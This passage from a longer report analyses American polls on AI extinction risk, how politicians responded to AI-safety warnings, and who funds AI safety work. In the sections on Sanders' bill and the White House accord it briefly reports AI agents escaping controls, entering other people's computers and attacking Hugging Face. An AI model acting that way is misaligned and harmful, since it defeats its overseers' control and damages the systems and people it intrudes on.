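Politico reported the larger total, in a sentence quoted by Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*: "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." Since 37% called the risk significant, an editor who wanted to calm readers could have used the same number by reporting that 63% did not.

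Respondents had to decide for themselves what "moderate" meant. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might call that moderate because so much is at stake, and so might someone who puts it at 30%. Reporters can also confuse the share who chose one answer with the share who chose that answer or a higher one. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish article on the poll, reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's called the risk moderate, but those figures roughly match the shares who chose moderate or higher.

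The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That question measures worry about a possibility. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, pointed out that a similar YouGov question is ambiguous, since people may be rating how likely the outcome is or how bad it would be. Parents, for example, can be very concerned about meningitis and still think their child is unlikely to catch it.

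The two lowest figures come from questions that asked more directly about probability. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports that 33% saw a high risk of extinction in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

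| Poll in 2026 | What people rated | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Chance of extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | Risk of extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |
| Politico, September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Significant or higher | 37% |
| Politico, September | The same | Moderate or higher | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that AI could threaten survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

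Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans appear to see extinction by AI as a serious possibility, and roughly another third are uneasy about it.

Some of these beliefs may not be very firm. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 60% that it was likely to help solve problems like cancer and climate change, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have agreed with both. Some people may agree with any dramatic statement a pollster puts to them, though AI could conceivably help solve these problems and later destroy humanity.

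Advocacy groups also commission polls, and the wording of their questions needs a closer look. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition probably raised the figure, since few people would expect good results from anything built without proper safeguards.

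### Has opinion moved?

In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The pollsters recruit different people and offer different answers, so the lower figure doesn't show that a month of warnings about extinction reassured people. Only a question that one pollster repeats in the same words can show a change, and Our World in Data observes that such data on AI are rare.

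YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked 20,810 people in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), then 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the third poll, and YouGov (2025) reports the last two.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
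| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The June 2025 survey had about 1,100 participants and a margin of error of about four points. If the March survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The six-point rise that spring only just exceeds this. Concern seems to have fallen during 2024 and recovered by mid-2025, without clearly passing its April 2023 level.

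The first poll was taken days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, so it can't show their effect. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the May statement on extinction and Britain's AI Safety Summit all followed, yet concern was slightly lower in November than in April. Concern recovered in 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. At the same time, Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That share was 46% in the spring of 2026, according to YouGov (2026), so the book had no visible effect on it.

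In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The poll doesn't belong in the series because "a technology" also includes nuclear weapons.

Other repeated questions give a similar picture. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The jump coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, and the data can't separate their possible effects. In Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%.

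Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question shortly before and after the warnings of September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but each poll had a three-point margin of error, so the rise could easily be chance. It is also small given that 69% had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and got nearly the same result at the end of September as in March.

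Neither question mentions extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers. Still, the most heavily publicised warnings so far appear to have had little effect on people's general view of AI, which was already poor.

### What worries people more than extinction

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI there. The overlap must therefore be tiny:

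27% − 25% = 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two

6% − 2% = 4% ranked AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely

About two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did so for some other reason. The headline's claim that the rest "don't care" is too strong, because voters could choose only two issues, and one who chose rent and healthcare had no choice left for AI. The poll also predates the attack on Hugging Face.

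Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can shift quickly. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

Feeling powerless may be another reason. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was going (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

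When pollsters list several dangers, extinction usually comes low. The October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos found these shares seeing a "high risk" of each:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
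| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% |

More people also worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same order in a September poll. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

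Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports, in Greek, on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. In April 2026, corrupt officials ranked first, a world war second, harm from AI to politics third, and harm from AI to the economy seventh.

All these figures are American. In Britain, YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to people about AI, and 32% raised scams, deepfakes and other misuse, while 26% raised ethics and fairness. The interviews show which concerns come to mind in conversation, but they don't give the share of people who expect extinction, so we can't tell from them whether the British fear it more or less than Americans do.

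Worry about jobs has grown faster than worry about extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. But most people expect the job losses to fall on others. In YouGov's surveys, 35% of employed Americans were concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI in July 2023, and 36% were in the spring of 2026. In the same spring survey, 46% expected AI to be bad for society, but only 28% expected it to be bad for their own lives.

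Data centres are different because people can expect one to affect them personally. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). None of these complaints depends on how capable AI is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes this opposition and the fear of extinction as separate, rather than as two forms of the same hostility. The polls support that reading, so it is risky to count every opponent of a data centre as someone who fears superintelligence.

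### Why frightened people keep using chatbots

More Americans are using AI, but most remain suspicious of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who said they had never used it fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026, yet 76% thought they could trust the information it produced only some of the time or hardly ever.

In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Katherine Ognyanova explains that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". More than a quarter of Americans use it every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters like loans or parole without human supervision. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot is at a disadvantage if she refuses, and her refusal does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Her continued use is therefore poor evidence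 that she isn't afraid of AI, just as driving to work is poor evidence that someone isn't worried about climate change.

Regular users tend to be less negative about AI. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that it would be good for society, and 27% that it would be bad. Chapman's survey found that 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Familiarity might reassure people, or those who were less worried to begin with might be more willing to try AI.

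In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of people overall. This fits Field's finding that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least worried, though people who rate their own knowledge highly may not actually know more.

### Slowing, stopping and trust

Public support for slowing AI predates Dario Amodei's essay. In April 2023 almost 70% of respondents to a YouGov poll backed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that a poll that summer for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 72% of voters favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up. The group's advocacy probably doesn't explain the result, because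 Reuters and Ipsos found in September 2026 that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and only 13% thought it would be bad.

Support for stopping depends more on the choices a poll offers. When Politico offered two positions, 48% chose the one that said AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% chose the one that said development should continue because of the benefits. There was no option for slower progress, and anyone who wanted a pause also had to accept that AI was good enough. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% preferred to slow down.

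Large majorities also favour rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. But agreeing required no sacrifice from respondents, and none of these questions covered what people would give up for safer AI, such as a cheaper service or a rise in their pension fund.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies with the question. 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in late September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called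 the risks of AI very serious.

The parties may be moving apart. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In AP-NORC's late September poll, taken after President Trump had come out against a slowdown, the figures were 76% and 54%. Republicans may have followed him, but the change could also come from differences between the two surveys.

Distrust of AI companies is widespread and not mainly partisan. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

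Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings about the end of humanity, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. Someone can think an executive is honest about the danger but careless in handling it, which gives them more reason to be afraid. Neither political party has much of the public's trust on AI. When AP-NORC asked Americans which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

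## How politicians have used the warnings and the criticisms

A senator who quotes Geoffrey Hinton may have changed her mind because of him, or she may have wanted a famous name for a bill she was going to write anyway. Three kinds of evidence help to tell these apart:

- She says that a book, an article or a person influenced her.
- An official text, such as a bill or a veto message, repeats an argument closely enough to show where it came from.
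- Her decision follows soon after a publication, and other causes explain it badly.

All of this evidence can mislead. Politicians like to credit respectable sources, and they may borrow an argument to justify a decision they have already made. Timing is the least reliable evidence, because people tend to publish warnings about AI when AI is already in the news. A case is most convincing when more than one kind of evidence supports it and the politician did something she had not already planned.

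### Britain and the US Senate in 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and left AI to existing regulators. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction six days later.

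In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. He also chose Ian Hogarth to run a new government team on advanced AI. In a Financial Times essay that April, Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In an October speech shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the extinction statement but added that people should not lose sleep over the risk.

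Sunak repeated the warning word for word and his policy had changed within three months, which is good evidence that the warning influenced him. ChatGPT would probably have prompted some British response anyway, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in something, but neither explains why the summit concentrated on extreme risks. The executives' visit came before the statement, however, so private access may have mattered more than publicity. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley was also milder than Sunak's speech. It referred to "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

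At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a warning about humanity's survival became a discussion of jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a remark Altman had made in 2015 about superhuman AI threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not described his worst fear. Blumenthal had opened the hearing with a fake recording of his own voice reading words by ChatGPT, which suggests that AI's ability to imitate people had caught the senators' interest.

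Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July. The witnesses influenced Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, who in September proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, much as Altman had suggested in May. Congress did not pass their proposal.

### Fei-Fei Li and the veto of SB 1047

Critics had more success in California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It could also have made them liable for catastrophes they had not taken reasonable care to prevent. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, so it was a direct attempt to turn the warnings into law.

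On 6 August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the bill in Fortune. She argued that developers can't foresee everything other people will do with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on open ones. She expected universities to suffer, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. The venture-capital firm a16z, which opposed the bill, had invested in her new company.

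Ten days later Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, publicly opposed the bill and cited Li by name as someone whose judgement she relied on. She also had other reasons to object. She represents San Francisco, and eight other Californian Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto the day before.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message of 29 September drew less on Li's article. He objected that the bill overlooked smaller models and ignored whether a model was used for something risky, and he did not repeat her arguments about open models and universities. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he clearly trusted Li, since he announced at the same time that she would help the state develop better rules.

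OpenAI, Google and Meta had also lobbied against SB 1047, and Newsom had said publicly that month that he worried about its effect on the state's AI industry. He might well have vetoed the bill without Li's article. The article probably made the veto easier to defend, because he could point to an eminent scientist instead of three rich companies.

The victory didn't last. Li and her fellow advisers recommended that developers disclose more about safety. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that drew on their work. In September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

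### J. D. Vance and the renamed institutes

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also repeated the regulatory capture argument almost exactly, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules are meant to benefit the public or the company.

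The critics probably did not change Vance's mind. He had made the same point in July 2024, when he was a senator, and before entering politics he had worked in venture capital, where the argument is common. American policy changed in January 2025 because voters had elected a different president, who brought in people with different views.

Three months after Paris, Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, the forecast co-written by Scott Alexander. Few politicians have named a text about AI risk so precisely. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In *AI 2027*, a race between the United States and China is a major cause of human extinction. Vance appears to have treated the race as a reason to doubt a pause, although the forecast could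 also be read as a reason to seek one.

Reading it also produced no visible change in policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans from large AI developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had written the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

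Both governments also renamed the institutes they had founded to test advanced AI. Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would keep working on chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, although many people saw the change as a retreat from the warnings of 2023. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the change did nothing for critics who wanted more attention to present harms such as discrimination. A wish to please Washington would explain the timing just as well as any argument about AI.

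The American AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives its third name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Bostrom's most famous term, but it is in the name only because President Trump likes it. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". Politicians' use of a writer's term is poor evidence of his influence unless they also adopt his argument.

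### Two essays and the White House

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body backed by the AI industry, and he then presented the idea to White House staff in person. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* traces the administration's subsequent plan for a regulator to that essay. The plan was modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Officials circulated a draft order before the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

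The plan for the regulator stalled after several technology executives spoke to Trump. Mint reports that Mark Zuckerberg asked only for regulators who shared Trump's preference for light regulation. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, credits Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk with stopping the plan. Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown around the same time, so his support apparently did not extend to the regulator.

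David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had won a similar victory in May. After a last-minute call from him, Trump dropped an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy and later got Trump to sign a weaker version. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system.

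Amodei's essay of 12 September also affected the White House, but it had the opposite effect to the one he wanted. Ifeng's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, attributes part of Trump's anger about AI safety that week to the essay. Trump's aides thought it had stirred up anxiety and made trouble for the government, though people in the AI industry considered it fairly moderate. Trump called fears about AI safety a hoax. On 14 September he said that the only regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned an event where Sacks and Huang were on stage, and Huang put him on speaker to tell the audience that robots would not take over.

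Hassabis's essay proposed a specific institution to officials, and he then explained it to them privately. Amodei's essay became front-page news seven weeks before an election and put pressure on a president who sees AI as a support for the stock market and a contest with China. Publicity can evidently make it harder for a politician to agree. Neither essay has yet led to a binding rule.

### Sanders, Bannon and the bill to ban superintelligence

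Nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Bernie Sanders told them that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Steve Bannon spoke next, called AI the defining issue of the age and accused its developers of arrogance. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

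Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. They define superintelligence as any AI that outperforms humans in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity. Developers would have to pause advanced work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and could review their models. Anyone who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

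The bill is the clearest case in American politics of an official text repeating the AI-risk arguments. It is about capability and loss of control, and a pause on all advanced AI would be hard to justify as a remedy for deepfakes or electricity prices. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, Sanders (2025) cited a public discussion with Hinton as a source of some of his information and wrote of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He published that in December 2025, so his fear can't have come from Coxon or the summer's hacks.

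In September he hosted a briefing with experts for his colleagues, and Hinton briefed members of Congress that autumn. A briefing is evidence that politicians heard an argument from someone they respect, but not that they changed their minds, and those who attend may already be worried.

The incidents did give Sanders a better case. His office justified the bill by listing AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped controls or entered other people's computers, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Employees of AI companies also helped. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

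Republican leaders were not persuaded, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies, not Congress, should police safety. Even so, the House was preparing to vote that week on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, as WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports. Johnson was responding to voters' anxiety about AI, but only to their concern about electricity bills.

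### A voluntary accord and a new Congress

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing regulation, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nothing in the accord is compulsory. The table lists it with three other federal measures from 2026.

| Measure | Main contents | Force | Position in early December |
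|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, June | Developers can share models with the government before release | Voluntary | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Government auditors inside AI companies, and power to stop models that pose a catastrophic risk | Binding | Under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI | Binding, with prison terms | Introduced |
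| White House accord, September | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | First deadlines set |

The wording of the accord's first commitments suggests that the attack on Hugging Face moved the White House more than warnings of human extinction did. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and to introduce controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the announcement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord also let Trump claim, five weeks before the midterm elections, that he had acted, without creating a regulator.

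Democrats won those elections easily, with majorities of 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many of those voters had superintelligence in mind. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside a few local races and ballot measures. He argues that the result will still decide what happens to AI, and he expects Congress to pass a strong safety law early in 2027.

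That may be too optimistic. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. If every Democrat voted for a bill, the number of Republicans needed would be

60 − 56 = 4 senators to end a filibuster

67 − 56 = 11 senators and 290 − 259 = 31 representatives to override a veto

Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a heavy defeat, but Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. It describes gridlock as a real possibility and predicts investigations before legislation. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

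The FRONTIER Act is the most interesting evidence of the warnings' influence since the election. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that her new draft would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and Bostrom and his successors kept writing about it for years when hardly any politician had heard of it. AI companies now say that their own models do much of this work, which probably persuaded Trahan's staff more than any book did. But without the older argument, it would not be obvious why a law should single out this use of AI.

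By December, Congress had other reasons for urgency. Huang had admitted to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and lawmakers questioned him about advanced chips that might have reached Beijing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says his testimony added to the pressure for regulation. That week, Sanders said AI should be treated as a national emergency. By then, the House had a bipartisan caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

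### Warnings, incidents, lobbying and data centres

The security incidents are the most likely to have moved politicians who had not taken a position before. A politician can support a law against rogue hacking without having an opinion about extinction. The incidents appear in the accord and in a letter from ten House members of both parties, who cited escaped agents when they asked for faster votes on AI bills (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions the letter).

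The timing makes the effect of Coxon's resignation harder to judge. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in July, but the Assembly, Warren's support for a pause and the bill to ban superintelligence all came within about two weeks of his posts, which suggests the September coverage had some effect. But Congress is usually away in August, the Assembly must have taken weeks to organise, and politicians facing a November election had good reason to speak up in September anyway. The publicity also came too late for a quick law. Everett and Gold judged on 16 September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

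Lobbying has mainly slowed or blocked AI regulation. Executives and investors helped to stop SB 1047, shrink the executive order of May and stall the plan for a regulator. The reports about the White House rely on unnamed officials, but they all describe Trump changing course after phone calls from people he knows. A critic whose article supports what such callers want will look influential, even if the calls caused the change.

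Anger over data centres has produced the most votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection from data centres' energy costs. No measure based on fear of superintelligence has come close to that level of support. Voters who oppose a data centre for its noise may elect someone who also wants to pause AI. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

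The evidence suggests that the warnings have influenced what politicians propose more than whether they act. Sanders's ban and Trahan's clause on self-improvement depend on ideas from the AI-risk literature. But politicians became willing to act for other reasons (hacked companies, electricity bills and an approaching election), and they have passed very little federal law so far.

### Why both left and right joined

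The alliance at the Assembly dates back to at least October 2025, when Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence alongside Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, also signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the Future of Life Institute organised that statement too, so persistent recruiting partly explains the alliance.

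The recruiting worked because both sides already distrusted the same people. Sanders objects that a few billionaires are making decisions for everybody to get richer. Bannon says that technology leaders have money and power but not the public's trust. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who has fought Sanders over healthcare and climate policy writes that he could have written the senator's article himself. Disputes about online censorship had made him fear the technology companies, and he also expected automation to destroy jobs. Bannon told the Assembly, "We're not doomers," and none of these objections requires a high p(doom).

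The warnings gave the left and right something else to agree on. They have long disagreed about what technology companies do wrong, with the left complaining about wages and monopolies and the right about censorship. Losing control of AI would be bad for both, so they can agree on a warning about it without settling the older argument. Religious conservatives and trade unions can also accept the principle that humans should stay in charge, one of the 33 principles the institute issued in March 2026.

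The coalition is based on distrust, and its members disagree about policy. Sanders wants a treaty with China and compares it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wants to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The conservative writer in The Blaze is reluctant to call for any new regulation. They could all oppose a law that stopped states from regulating AI, but they would struggle to agree on a federal law to regulate it.

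Some on the left also object to appearing alongside people on the right. Liz Shuler, who leads America's main union federation, and Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the country's biggest teachers' unions, appeared at the Assembly. So did Amy Kremer, who organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the unions of joining hands with fascists.

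Trump's opposition makes the alliance harder for elected Republicans than for Bannon, who doesn't face voters. Fiefia's experience in Utah suggests that defying the White House on AI doesn't have to end a Republican's career. Four months after a White House letter helped stop his safety bill, he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

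## Who pays for the warnings and for the criticism, and what publicity does to funding

The Future of Life Institute, which brought Sanders and Bannon together, owes most of its wealth to cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. The institute published its pause letter almost two years later, so in this case the money came before the publicity. It is less clear whether publicity also brings in money.

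### Donors to AI safety

The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | Commitments | Compared with the year before |
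|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | – |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | At least 2.8 times |

Most of this money doesn't pay for warnings. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years.

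Opponents sometimes give much higher figures. The Bull Moose Project reported that a network of "doomers" centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post repeated the figure in an article that the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls deceptive. Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare. According to a count quoted by Longterm Wiki, only about $336 million, or 12%, of the $2.8 billion that Coefficient donated up to 2024 went to AI safety. That count uses a different method from Coefficient's own totals, so the two aren't directly comparable.

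Smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose fund gave roughly $35 million in 2025. Much larger sums may come from Anthropic. At the share price after the flotation, its seven co-founders' pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity is worth at least

7 × $20 billion × 0.8 = $112 billion

They could give it to any cause over many years, and the shares could fall. But if even a small part of it went to AI safety research, the field would depend heavily on the financial success of a company whose products it studies.

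Donors have also paid for journalism and video. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 and later published a favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The money was for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth", and the timing doesn't show that the grant influenced the review. Rational Animations, which makes animated films about AI risk and related subjects, has received about $4.4 million in grants.

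### Money behind the critics

Critics have no common funder because they want different things. Charitable foundations support the AI ethics institutes with far smaller sums than Coefficient's. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million each from the Ford and MacArthur foundations in 2021, and another $1.1 million from Ford in August 2023. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is about 50 times as large as those three grants combined.

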